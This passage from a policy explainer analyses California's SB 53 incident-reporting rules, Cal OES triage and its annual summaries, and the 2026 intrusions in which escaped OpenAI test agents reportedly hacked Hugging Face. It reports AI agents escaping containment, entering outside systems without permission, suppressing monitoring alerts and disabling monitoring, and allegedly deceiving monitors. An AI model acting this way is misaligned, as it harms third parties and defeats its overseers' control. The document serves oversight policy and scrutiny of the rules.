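KQED contrasted this with California's rules on data breaches, which require hacked companies to disclose them. No equivalent rule required AI developers to disclose escapes from their test environments, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so when KQED published its article. Voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the 2025 expert report, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies in a study by his Stanford group regularly reported incidents.

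The hack of Hugging Face is a poor example of harm caused by the exemption. Cal OES said the event did not meet the reporting threshold, so OpenAI may not have filed a report that could be released. The details came from the companies and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave limited access. For the public to get an official account of a similar event, the threshold would have to be lower and the public would need access to the report.

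The changes under discussion in late 2026 address the threshold more directly. According to CalMatters, Governor Newsom's September order covered wider incident reporting, outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and a "kill switch". CalMatters does not mention public access to reports. If the Legislature widened the reporting duty but left section 22757.13(f) unchanged, Cal OES would learn much more, while the public would still depend mostly on summaries and voluntary disclosures.

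Releasing redacted reports after a delay would answer much of the security argument. It would reassure employees less, because they could still lose a job or be recognized years later. The Legislature would therefore have reason to treat the reports developers must file differently from those individuals choose to make.

### What a journalist or researcher can still request

The exemption covers the reports themselves, not every record about the reporting system. A request has a better chance if it asks for existing documents, because agencies do not generally have to write new ones or answer questions. These are the most promising records:

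| Record | What it could show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Logs or running totals of reports from developers and the public | Whether anyone uses the portal, without waiting for the annual summary | Very small numbers might identify a developer |
| Blank portal form, review criteria and rules on how long to keep reports | What Cal OES asks and how it chooses which public reports to review | Section 7923.600 exempts Cal OES's "security procedures" |
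| Job descriptions, staffing charts and budget requests | How many people review reports and what expertise they have | Staff may have other duties, which makes the time spent on SB 53 hard to count |
| Contracts for the portal and for outside consultants | Who built the system and which companies may handle reports | The agency may remove prices, trade secrets or security details |
| Confidentiality agreements with other agencies | Whether shared copies have the protection described in section 7921.505 | An agreement may reveal a confidential investigation |
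| Letters in which large developers choose their own schedule for risk summaries | Which companies consider themselves large frontier developers | Cal OES may argue that the letters belong to the exempt reports |

The letters in the last row could be especially informative. The exemption does not clearly cover a letter that contains only a schedule, because that is not a report of a risk assessment.

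Bommasani told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. Staffing records can give some information about those resources. If Cal OES refuses to release a contract or staffing document in full, the requester can ask for a copy with only the exempt parts removed.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page is worth checking before writing a records request, because it already links to the law and quotes the duty to send risk summaries. The request should describe the records, give a date range and ask the agency to identify any exemption it relies on.

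The agency has 10 days to tell the requester whether it has records it can disclose, give its reasons and estimate when it will provide the records, according to LCW's *AB 370* (2025), a law firm's update for public agencies. The agency can take longer in unusual circumstances. Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026) explains that the period becomes 10 business days from 1 January 2027. The deadline for a request that arrives on Monday 1 March 2027 will be 15 March instead of 11 March.

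A second change on the same date affects researchers who use AI to write or send requests. AI agents will not be able to make requests in their own right, but a person may still use an AI tool if the number and frequency of requests are consistent with ordinary human participation. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, wanted to stop automated systems from swamping public agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

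It is unclear whether anyone has tested SB 53's exemption. Neither Mission Local nor KQED mentioned a records request in their articles on the Hugging Face hack. A researcher can find out by asking Cal OES and the Attorney General for any earlier records requests about SB 53 and the replies, since that correspondence is normally a public record.

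## How reports are reviewed and counted in the annual summaries

Because incident reports are exempt from public records requests, most people will learn about them only through the annual summaries. Those summaries count only the reports that Cal OES and the Attorney General have reviewed.

### Which reports Cal OES has to review

Under the Act, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. In a California statute, "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" leaves a choice, so Cal OES must review a developer's report but can legally ignore one from a member of the public, such as a hospital.

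Whether Cal OES has to review a report depends on who files it, not on how serious the incident is. For example, it has to review a developer's report of a warehouse worker's broken arm, but it doesn't have to read a hospital's report of five deaths.

Some discretion makes practical sense because anyone can use the incident portal, and some people will probably use it to complain about a chatbot's bad advice or pass on a news story. Requiring Cal OES to study every submission could delay its work on the serious ones. But Cal OES also needs public reports to learn what developers have missed or left out. The Legislature could have required a brief check of every public report and left only the fuller review to Cal OES's discretion.

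The Act does not define "review". It could mean reading a report once, or checking the facts with the developer and deciding whether the event qualifies. Someone at Cal OES presumably has to look at a public report to decide whether to review it. If that first look counts as a review, every public report that someone looks at can enter the annual summary, but otherwise most may never enter it.

The Act also sets no deadline for Cal OES to review a report, although a developer must report an incident within 15 days. CalMatters did not list such a deadline among the experts' recommendations of November 2026.

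The Act also does not expressly let Cal OES investigate. The agency can ask a developer for logs or an interview, but the Act gives it no power to demand them. The Attorney General is in a stronger position. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Under the November proposals, state officials could order a developer to halt a dangerous model, and Cal OES would have to investigate after each order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This requirement would not cover incidents that did not lead to a shutdown order.

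### Staff and triage

Michael Chen has been a specialist adviser on AI at Cal OES since June 2026, five months after the law took effect. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that advises state policymakers, employs him and placed him at the agency. CCST (2026) says his work emphasizes critical safety incidents, cyber defense and the risks of developers' internal use of AI. He reports to Matthew Sage, who commands the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

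Chen came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, where he contributed to a catalog of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. That experience is useful for sorting incident reports, but his role is to advise senior leadership, so someone else may decide which public reports to review. One appointment also does not show how many people read reports or how much time they have.

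Chen said he looked forward to reviewing developers' assessments of risk from internal use. The Act requires Cal OES to protect those assessments but does not expressly require it to review them. He also wanted to help California prepare "response plans and playbooks" for frontier AI risks, which suggests this work was unfinished in July.

Cal OES's reporting page lists no criteria for choosing which public reports to review. The Act expressly authorizes regulations only for recognizing federal reporting standards, so any criteria may be internal policy.

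Triage means choosing which cases to handle first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also urges the state to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Chen was one of the report's 13 authors, so Cal OES has an adviser who has already thought about how to put the law into practice.

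An example shows why the choice of criteria matters. Suppose four public reports arrive on the same morning:

- a hospital describes an AI agent that ignored an order to stop, after which two patients were injured;
- a retailer describes the theft of its customer records, apparently by an AI agent;
- an anonymous sender claims, without evidence, that a model is deceiving its developer and copying itself to outside servers;
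- a chatbot user complains about wrong tax advice.

If Cal OES prioritized reports of injuries, it would start with the hospital report. If it ranked reports by the worst possible outcome, it would start with the anonymous claim, even though that report has the least support. Either way, staff could quickly set aside the tax complaint.

The retailer's report is harder to classify. It probably does not describe a critical safety incident, so a reviewer who judged each report separately might set it aside. But if three other retailers reported the same pattern of commands that week, the four reports together could indicate that a model had escaped its developer's control. Staff would notice this only if they compared reports that do not qualify individually.

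### What a public report can still do

A public report is most valuable when it reveals an incident that the developer has not reported. In the earlier example, a hospital's AI agent caused an outage on 9 November 2026. Suppose the administrator files a report on 12 November. Cal OES reads it, finds no matching report from the developer and calls the company on 16 November.

If the developer says it learned of the outage from the call, it has until 1 December to file. It could still refuse, arguing that the event was not a loss of control.

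Cal OES could then send the hospital's report to the Attorney General, who can investigate and sue. To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company was a large frontier developer, that the event was a critical safety incident, and that the company discovered it and missed the deadline.

The hospital's report can also help when the developer has filed its own. A developer may know which commands its model carried out but not that a patient received a second dose of a blood thinner. Cal OES could compare the two accounts and notice an injury or a failed stop command that the developer left out.

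An incident can enter the annual summary even if the developer never reports it, because the summary covers incidents reported by anyone, as long as someone at Cal OES has reviewed the report.

### The civil penalty

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The California Legislature did not provide a scale for severity, so a court would have to decide how serious a late report is compared with a concealed incident. A developer that concealed three incidents has presumably committed three violations and could owe up to $3 million. A report that arrives a month late is probably a single violation, because the Act does not count each day separately.

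These are small sums for the companies. Even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A large developer may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the penalty.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. National Law Review notes that the Act does not let private parties sue over a developer's noncompliance. The hospital therefore could not sue the developer under the Act for failing to report, though the injured patients might have claims under other laws.

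The Attorney General might be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law against a frontier developer too small for the SB 53 penalty. That law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and failing to report is arguably an unlawful one.

The state's lawsuit against OpenAI uses that law to seek $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* does not mention the SB 53 penalty, which is consistent with Cal OES's view that the hack did not have to be reported.

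### The two annual summaries

Cal OES must summarize critical safety incidents each year, and the Attorney General must summarize covered employees' reports.

| | Cal OES summary | Attorney General's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its previous summary | Covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous summary |
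| Recipients | The Legislature and the Governor | The Legislature and the Governor |
| What it must leave out | Anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits | The same information, and anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality |
| Start | 1 January 2027, then every year | 1 January 2027, then every year |

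The information in both summaries must be "anonymized and aggregated", so the agencies remove identities and combine individual cases, usually into totals. The Act does not specify which figures to include. Cal OES could give one total or divide the incidents by kind, by month, or by whether a developer or a member of the public reported them. It could also show how many involved internal use of a model, because the portal has to collect that information.

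The Attorney General's summary may omit many employees' concerns. It excludes reports that employees make only inside the company or to a federal authority. It also excludes a hotline call from a product engineer who is not a covered employee. The Act does not expressly require the Attorney General to review covered employees' reports, and if his office referred a hotline call to another agency without reviewing it, the summary might omit that call too.

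One event can appear in both summaries, so adding the two totals could count it twice. For example, if a safety evaluator tells the Attorney General about falsified logs and her company reports them to Cal OES, each agency may count the event once.

Neither summary was due by early December 2026, and neither appears to have come out early. Cal OES will probably post its summary on its *Reports to the Legislature* page, which already lists other reports by the Cybersecurity Integration Center. In August 2026 the page listed nothing on SB 53.

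The first summaries may appear after January 1, 2027. The Act requires them "beginning" on that date but requires the Department of Technology's recommendations "on or before" it, so an agency could argue that a summary later in 2027 complies. Delays have also happened before. Cal OES listed the center's report on fiscal year 2023–24 under 2025, at least six months after that year ended.

SB 53 requires the agencies to send their annual summaries to the Legislature and the Governor but does not require them to publish the summaries, although the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) said Cal OES would begin "publishing" them in 2027. The law's records exemption covers the underlying reports, not the summaries, so anyone should be able to request a copy of a summary if the agencies do not post it.

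### An invented year with 42 reports

Suppose Cal OES receives 40 reports from the public and two from developers in one year. It reviews both developer reports, as it must, and six of the public ones. The table shows how many separate incidents it could count.

| Reports | Number of reports | Incidents added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports, each about a different incident | 2 | 2 |
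| Reviewed public reports about one of those same incidents | 2 | 0 |
| Reviewed public reports about events that do not qualify | 3 | 0 |
| Reviewed public report about an incident that no developer reported | 1 | 1 |
| Public reports that Cal OES did not review | 34 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 3 |

The most natural total to publish is three incidents, because the Act refers to "critical safety incidents that have been reviewed". If Cal OES counted reviewed reports instead, the total would be eight. A summary should make clear whether its total counts incidents or reports.

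A reader who saw only the number three would know that Cal OES had reviewed three incidents, but not that the public had sent 40 reports or that 34 of them were unread. The reader also wouldn't know that one of the three incidents had come to light only because a member of the public reported it, which might mean that a developer had broken the law.

The missing figures, the numbers of reports received and reviewed, would allow a rough estimate of how many new incidents were in the reports Cal OES had not read. One in six of the reviewed public reports revealed a new incident. At the same rate, the 34 unread reports would contain five or six more. The real number would probably be lower if staff had chosen the most serious-looking reports to review.

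An unread report can still enter a later summary, because the summaries count reports by the date of review. Suppose that the next year the public files only 20 reports, but Cal OES hires more staff and reviews all 20 as well as the 34 left over. The number of public reports it reviews rises from six to 54, although the number it receives has fallen by half. If one in six again reveals a new incident, the public's reports add nine incidents to the total instead of one. A reader could easily conclude that AI had become much more dangerous, when the increase came from Cal OES clearing its backlog.

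An incident can also be reported in a later year than it happened. A developer that discovers an incident on 22 December has until 6 January to report it, and some incidents may take much longer to discover. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked "undetected for months" to hack other companies. Cal OES could avoid some confusion by giving the years in which the incidents happened as well as the number it reviewed.

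If the Legislature adopted the wider definition that the same order asked about, the total would probably jump again, even without an increase in dangerous events. Cal OES could publish totals under both definitions for at least one year so that readers could compare them.

### How a total of one can identify a company

Removing names does not always make a summary anonymous. Suppose there are only five frontier developers, all of them large, and Cal OES reports a total of one incident. If each company was equally likely to be involved, a reader would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the right one.

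Suppose the press had reported that a factory robot controlled by a model from one of the five companies ignored a stop command and injured a worker. Almost every reader would connect the total with that company. They would also learn that Cal OES had reviewed the accident and considered it a critical safety incident, a classification the company might have disputed.

But readers could be wrong, because Cal OES might have decided that the factory accident did not qualify and counted a secret incident at another company instead. Readers would then blame the wrong company, and the one with the secret incident would escape attention.

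The numbers in this example are realistic. LawAI's January 2026 count included only two publicly known frontier developers of any size, OpenAI and xAI. Even a longer list would probably be too short to keep a company anonymous.

Covered employees face a greater risk of being identified because a company knows who works on what. Suppose the Attorney General's summary mentioned one report about a test of whether a model could help someone make bioweapons. A developer that had recently run such a test with a team of three would have a short list of suspects. The duty to protect employees' confidentiality would be a good reason to leave out the subject of that report.

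Statisticians often suppress small counts by replacing any number below a chosen minimum with a blank or a phrase such as "fewer than 11". This is common in health statistics, where a count of one patient with a rare disease in a small town could reveal who the patient is. SB 53 does not set such a minimum for either summary.

Hiding one number may not be enough. Suppose the minimum is five and Cal OES reports nine incidents in total. Eight involved loss of control, none involved model weights or a catastrophic risk that caused harm, and the entry for deception is blank. Anyone can subtract eight from nine and see that there was one case of deception. To prevent this, Cal OES would also have to hide the total or another entry.

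With so few incidents, strict suppression could remove nearly everything useful. Under a minimum of 11, the invented year's total of three would appear as "fewer than 11". Legislators could not tell whether there had been no incidents or ten serious ones unless Cal OES sent them the individual reports, as the Act allows.

Cal OES could protect companies without withholding so much information. It could combine the four kinds of incident into one total, or give details only for several years combined. It could also publish how many public reports it received and how many it reviewed. If it received 40 and reviewed six, those figures would reveal little about any one company but would show how much of the public's information the agency had used.

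### How to read a zero

The first Cal OES summary could easily report no incidents, because the definition excludes many events that people would consider serious. According to Xinhua, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Unless at least one of those incidents injured someone or otherwise met the definition, Cal OES could correctly report zero for the same period.

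An agency can also report zero because it has not looked hard enough. In 2025 California reported that it had no high-risk automated systems making important decisions about people's lives. A year later it reported six, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). State agencies had been using some of them for years, including one that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The Department of Technology said it found more because it had evaluated agencies' answers more thoroughly and questioned the agencies about their systems.

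That second report also disclosed six systems that the department first flagged as high-risk and later decided were not. If Cal OES similarly published the number of events it reviewed and judged not to qualify, that would help readers interpret a count of zero. The table lists the main explanations for a zero and the evidence that could support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
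|---|---|
| No qualifying incident happened | Cal OES received reports from many sources, reviewed them all and found that none qualified |
| A developer missed an incident or did not report it | Accounts of a specific event from victims, employees or journalists |
| Cal OES had not yet reviewed the report | A backlog of unread reports |
| Cal OES decided that the event did not qualify | A count of rejected reports, with the reasons |
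| A developer was following a federal reporting standard instead | A Cal OES regulation that recognizes such a standard, and the developer's declaration that it will use it |

A zero's value as evidence also depends on how likely an incident is to reach Cal OES and be reviewed. Suppose each incident has a 50 percent chance. If one incident happened, the chance of a zero would be 50 percent. If four happened, it would be about 6 percent, so a zero would be fairly good evidence that there had not been many.

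This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which may not be true. If all four incidents happened at one company whose lawyers read "loss of control" narrowly, the same decision could keep all four out of the summary.

A zero in the Attorney General's summary is even harder to interpret. Covered employees may have seen nothing dangerous, reported a danger only inside the company, or kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. It would help to know how many covered employees each developer has, but SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state.

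If the Cal OES summary gives a zero without explanation, it is worth asking the agency how many reports it received from developers and from the public, and how many it had not yet reviewed.

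## What the reporting rules caught and missed in the 2026 agent intrusions

The best-known AI incident of 2026 will probably not appear in the first Cal OES summary. The state alleges that in July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed research environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). They spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they reached was five datasets (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

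SB 53 had been in force for six months by then. The hack clearly falls outside three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, and it is debatable whether it falls under the remaining one, deception of the developer.

### The four kinds of incident applied to the hack

The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. Even if they had reached a frontier model's weights that way, such unauthorized access would count only if it led to death or bodily injury, and there is no known injury from the hack.

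The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm does not. They carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and OpenAI called the episode evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But nothing Hugging Face has described comes near 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A risk normally materializes when the feared harm occurs, so it is hard to argue that the risk of a much worse attack materialized in this one, which did limited harm. The state also can't add up the harm from several escapes, because the harm must come from a single incident.

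"Loss of control" is the most natural description of the hack, which falls outside that category only because no one was injured. The July 2025 version of SB 53, which also counted financial damage, would probably have covered it, because Hugging Face could have cited the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems.

The part of the definition that covers deceiving the developer does not require an injury. In its complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, the state says that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the statutory language. The table lists the arguments on each part of the definition.

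| What the law requires | For reporting the hack | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The state alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors | The allegation is about the models in general, and breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception |
| It did so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | The agents left an environment that was supposed to contain them | They may have broken through the controls without deceiving anyone |
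| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior | The test measured hacking ability, not deception | A hacking test arguably invites a model to get around controls |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for days | They seem to have wanted to cheat on a test, reached little data and ran with reduced safeguards |

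The case for reporting the hack is weakest on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether they demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. A later discovery may fit the category better. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because the company was already using these agents, the exception for tests is less likely to apply. Suppressing an alert also looks more like deception than an escape does. OpenAI would still have had to report the discovery only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

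In its published statements, Cal OES said the hack did not have to be reported but did not explain how it treated the deception category. Jonathan Snow gave the agency's view on 10 August, before OpenAI published its longer account of the hack on 26 August. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) cites a Politico report that the hack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

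When Newsom signed the law, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) said that companies would have to notify the state of autonomous cyberattacks. But under the final law, an autonomous cyberattack is reportable as a catastrophic risk only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale.

### Whether anyone filed a report

The public doesn't know whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face or anyone else reported any of the 2026 intrusions to Cal OES. The agency's statement about the threshold doesn't show whether it received a report, because it could have been assessing either a report or the news coverage. Cal OES may be able to withhold any report under its exemption from public records requests. The annual summary would also probably omit a voluntary report about the hack.

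Cal OES may have received relevant information in OpenAI's summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. If OpenAI had assessed the danger of agents escaping from its tests, a summary could have alerted Cal OES before July. But these summaries cover risk assessments, so they need not describe any particular escape. OpenAI must also publish a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

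### How the facts came out

The public learned about the intrusions from the companies, outside researchers and the Attorney General. The main disclosures came over four months.

| Disclosure | Source | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI | 21 July |
| Similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta | Anthropic and Meta | Within days of OpenAI's announcement |
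| A longer account of the Hugging Face hack | OpenAI | 26 August |
| Unexpected activity by OpenAI's agents on US government websites | OpenAI | Late September |
| Internal agents able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI | Early October |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing | The Attorney General's complaint, based on OpenAI's own count | 16 November |

The government websites belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. KPBS reports that outside researchers also found incidents that OpenAI had not intended. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand for information from the company.

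Some of the events were months old when they became public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two that happened before the Hugging Face hack but came to light only after it. One was a May incident involving RubyGems, a software code repository, and the other was a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If California had required reports of such events, and OpenAI had noticed them promptly, Cal OES could have had a warning before July.

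The second condition matters because the reporting deadline depends on when a company discovers the incident. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for monitoring, so a company that watches its agents poorly may discover incidents late or never. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A lower threshold would therefore help only with incidents that someone notices.

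The Legislature had hoped for earlier warnings. In its findings in *California SB 53* (2025), it called timely reports essential for keeping authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". The law's definitions cover few escapes that hurt nobody, though such escapes can reveal these risks.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue over the hack whether or not it was a critical safety incident, because neither of the two claims in his complaint is under SB 53. He filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified defendants whom the state may name later.

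The first is under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying the hack "was entirely foreseeable".

The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which under California law is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that whatever society gains from unsafe testing is too little to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people who use the internet. It also wants OpenAI to give back any money or property it gained through unfair competition, according to IBTimes UK.

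The state could try to use an SB 53 violation to show that a practice was unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law. IBTimes UK, the Associated Press and CBS News do not mention such a violation in their accounts of the complaint. The complaint's claim about misleading statements resembles SB 53's ban on false statements, but that ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its framework. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge other safety promises without proving that they concerned a catastrophe.

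As IBTimes UK points out, the more than 80 losses of control are cases that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief failures that affected nobody outside the company. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office called the cases "cyber incidents".

The Attorney General's inquiry did bring out a much larger total than the 27 losses of control OpenAI had publicly disclosed, but it was less successful at getting details. The complaint says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

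OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its published reports and said it had notified the affected organizations. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had created a framework to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. His complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, but those disclosures don't establish that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

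The inquiry has also given the public another place to report. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invites anyone who knows about the hack, "or any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks", to use the reporting page on the Attorney General's website. Because the invitation isn't limited to critical safety incidents, the online retailer in the earlier example could report its data theft there. Before using the page, an employee should check which reports the law protects.

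### The dispute over the threshold

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks settling for that narrower law was a mistake. The outside audits and shutdown requirement in his vetoed bill, SB 1047, might have made an escape less likely or easier to stop. For incident reporting, SB 53's own July 2025 text is a more useful comparison than SB 1047.

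On 4 September, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois, who wrote their own states' AI safety laws, also asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the pact as a replacement for laws.

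OpenAI has also asked for a stronger SB 53. In an August LinkedIn post, it said developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

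A monitoring duty would address the problem of undiscovered incidents. The passage Engadget quotes calls for companies to look for serious incidents but does not explicitly require them to report those incidents to the state. Its definition of a serious incident is also narrow. The next table compares that definition with current law and with a simple rule that would make every loss of control reportable.

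| Event in 2026 | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition of a serious incident | Every loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, unless it counts as deception | Yes | Yes |
| Agents access non-public data from Australian government websites | No known ground | Probably | Yes |
| An agent escapes during training and uses an outside chatbot | No known ground | Probably not, without a security breach and confidential data | Yes |
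| Internal agents are able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Possibly, as deception | No, because no third party is involved | Depends on how the law defines control |

The chatbot episode happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, the company detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The episode did no known harm, but a report of it would have shown Cal OES that the new safeguards could detect an escape without stopping it.

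Sources disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Constantin says the company once fought it. Engadget dates the company's opposition to 2024, but the bill before the Legislature that year was SB 1047. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of trying to "gut" the bill by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on AI evaluations. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards. Calvin's accusation and Kwon's reply are both in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

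Much of the industry's case in 2025 was against state regulation in general. Jacobs reports that Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, thought SB 53 could discourage startups, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. The trade groups' complaints about the 15-day deadline and about hackers reaching the state's files are more relevant to the threshold, because making more events reportable would give companies more reports to prepare and Cal OES more sensitive information to protect.

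The volume of reports is a better argument for a high threshold. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, and it could miss serious cases if developers had to report each small act of disobedience by an AI agent. But the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI counted would be manageable for one company, especially if minor ones needed only a few lines. A law could also require immediate reports of escapes that reach outside systems and periodic totals of other escapes.

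A wider definition would also need to be clear. LawAI found that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the European Union's AI Office, and that it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the EU's rules cover may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting those rules in light of their purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. California's undefined terms, such as "loss of control", could cause the same uncertainty even if the injury requirement were removed.

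In an executive order on 18 September, Governor Newsom directed the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend by 16 November how to make more loss-of-control incidents reportable, CalMatters reports. Cal OES was now helping to reconsider a threshold it had applied to the Hugging Face hack a few weeks earlier. Wiener commended the order and said his 2024 proposals were still guiding policy.

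### What the November report proposes

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November, recommends wider reporting of safety incidents to government agencies and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. According to the Governor's summary in Random Lengths News, it also recommends requiring developers to have verified plans for containing dangerous models. Neither that summary nor CalMatters' account gives a new definition of a critical safety incident.

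Whether a repeat of the Hugging Face hack must be reported will depend on the wording of that definition. CalMatters notes that the report deals only with catastrophic risk. A bill could treat an escape as a warning of catastrophe and require developers to report it even if the escape did no harm. But if a bill still required proof of materially increased catastrophic risk, a developer could make many of the same arguments for not reporting.

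A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, like SB 53, sets different deadlines according to severity.

A report on the Hugging Face hack would have been preliminary under either a 48-hour or a 15-day deadline. If OpenAI had discovered its agents' role on 21 July, the day the company announced it, those deadlines would have fallen on 23 July and 5 August, but OpenAI did not publish its longer account until 26 August. A 48-hour report would mainly let the state check whether agents were still active and warn other possible victims. The developer could add the explanation later in an amended report.

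The published accounts of the recommendations include no changes to the public's reporting channel. Members of the public have no reporting deadline, so the new one would not affect them. A wider definition would affect them if the Legislature kept one definition for everyone, because Hugging Face or the online retailer could then report an intrusion without having to show an injury. Cal OES could still decline to review their reports unless the Legislature changed that rule too.

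The recommendations need legislation, which legislators can introduce from 7 December. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to apply immediately. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's progress on independent evaluation but did not mention the 48-hour deadline in the statement CalMatters quotes. Wiener will not be in Sacramento to carry the bill because he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November. He has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.
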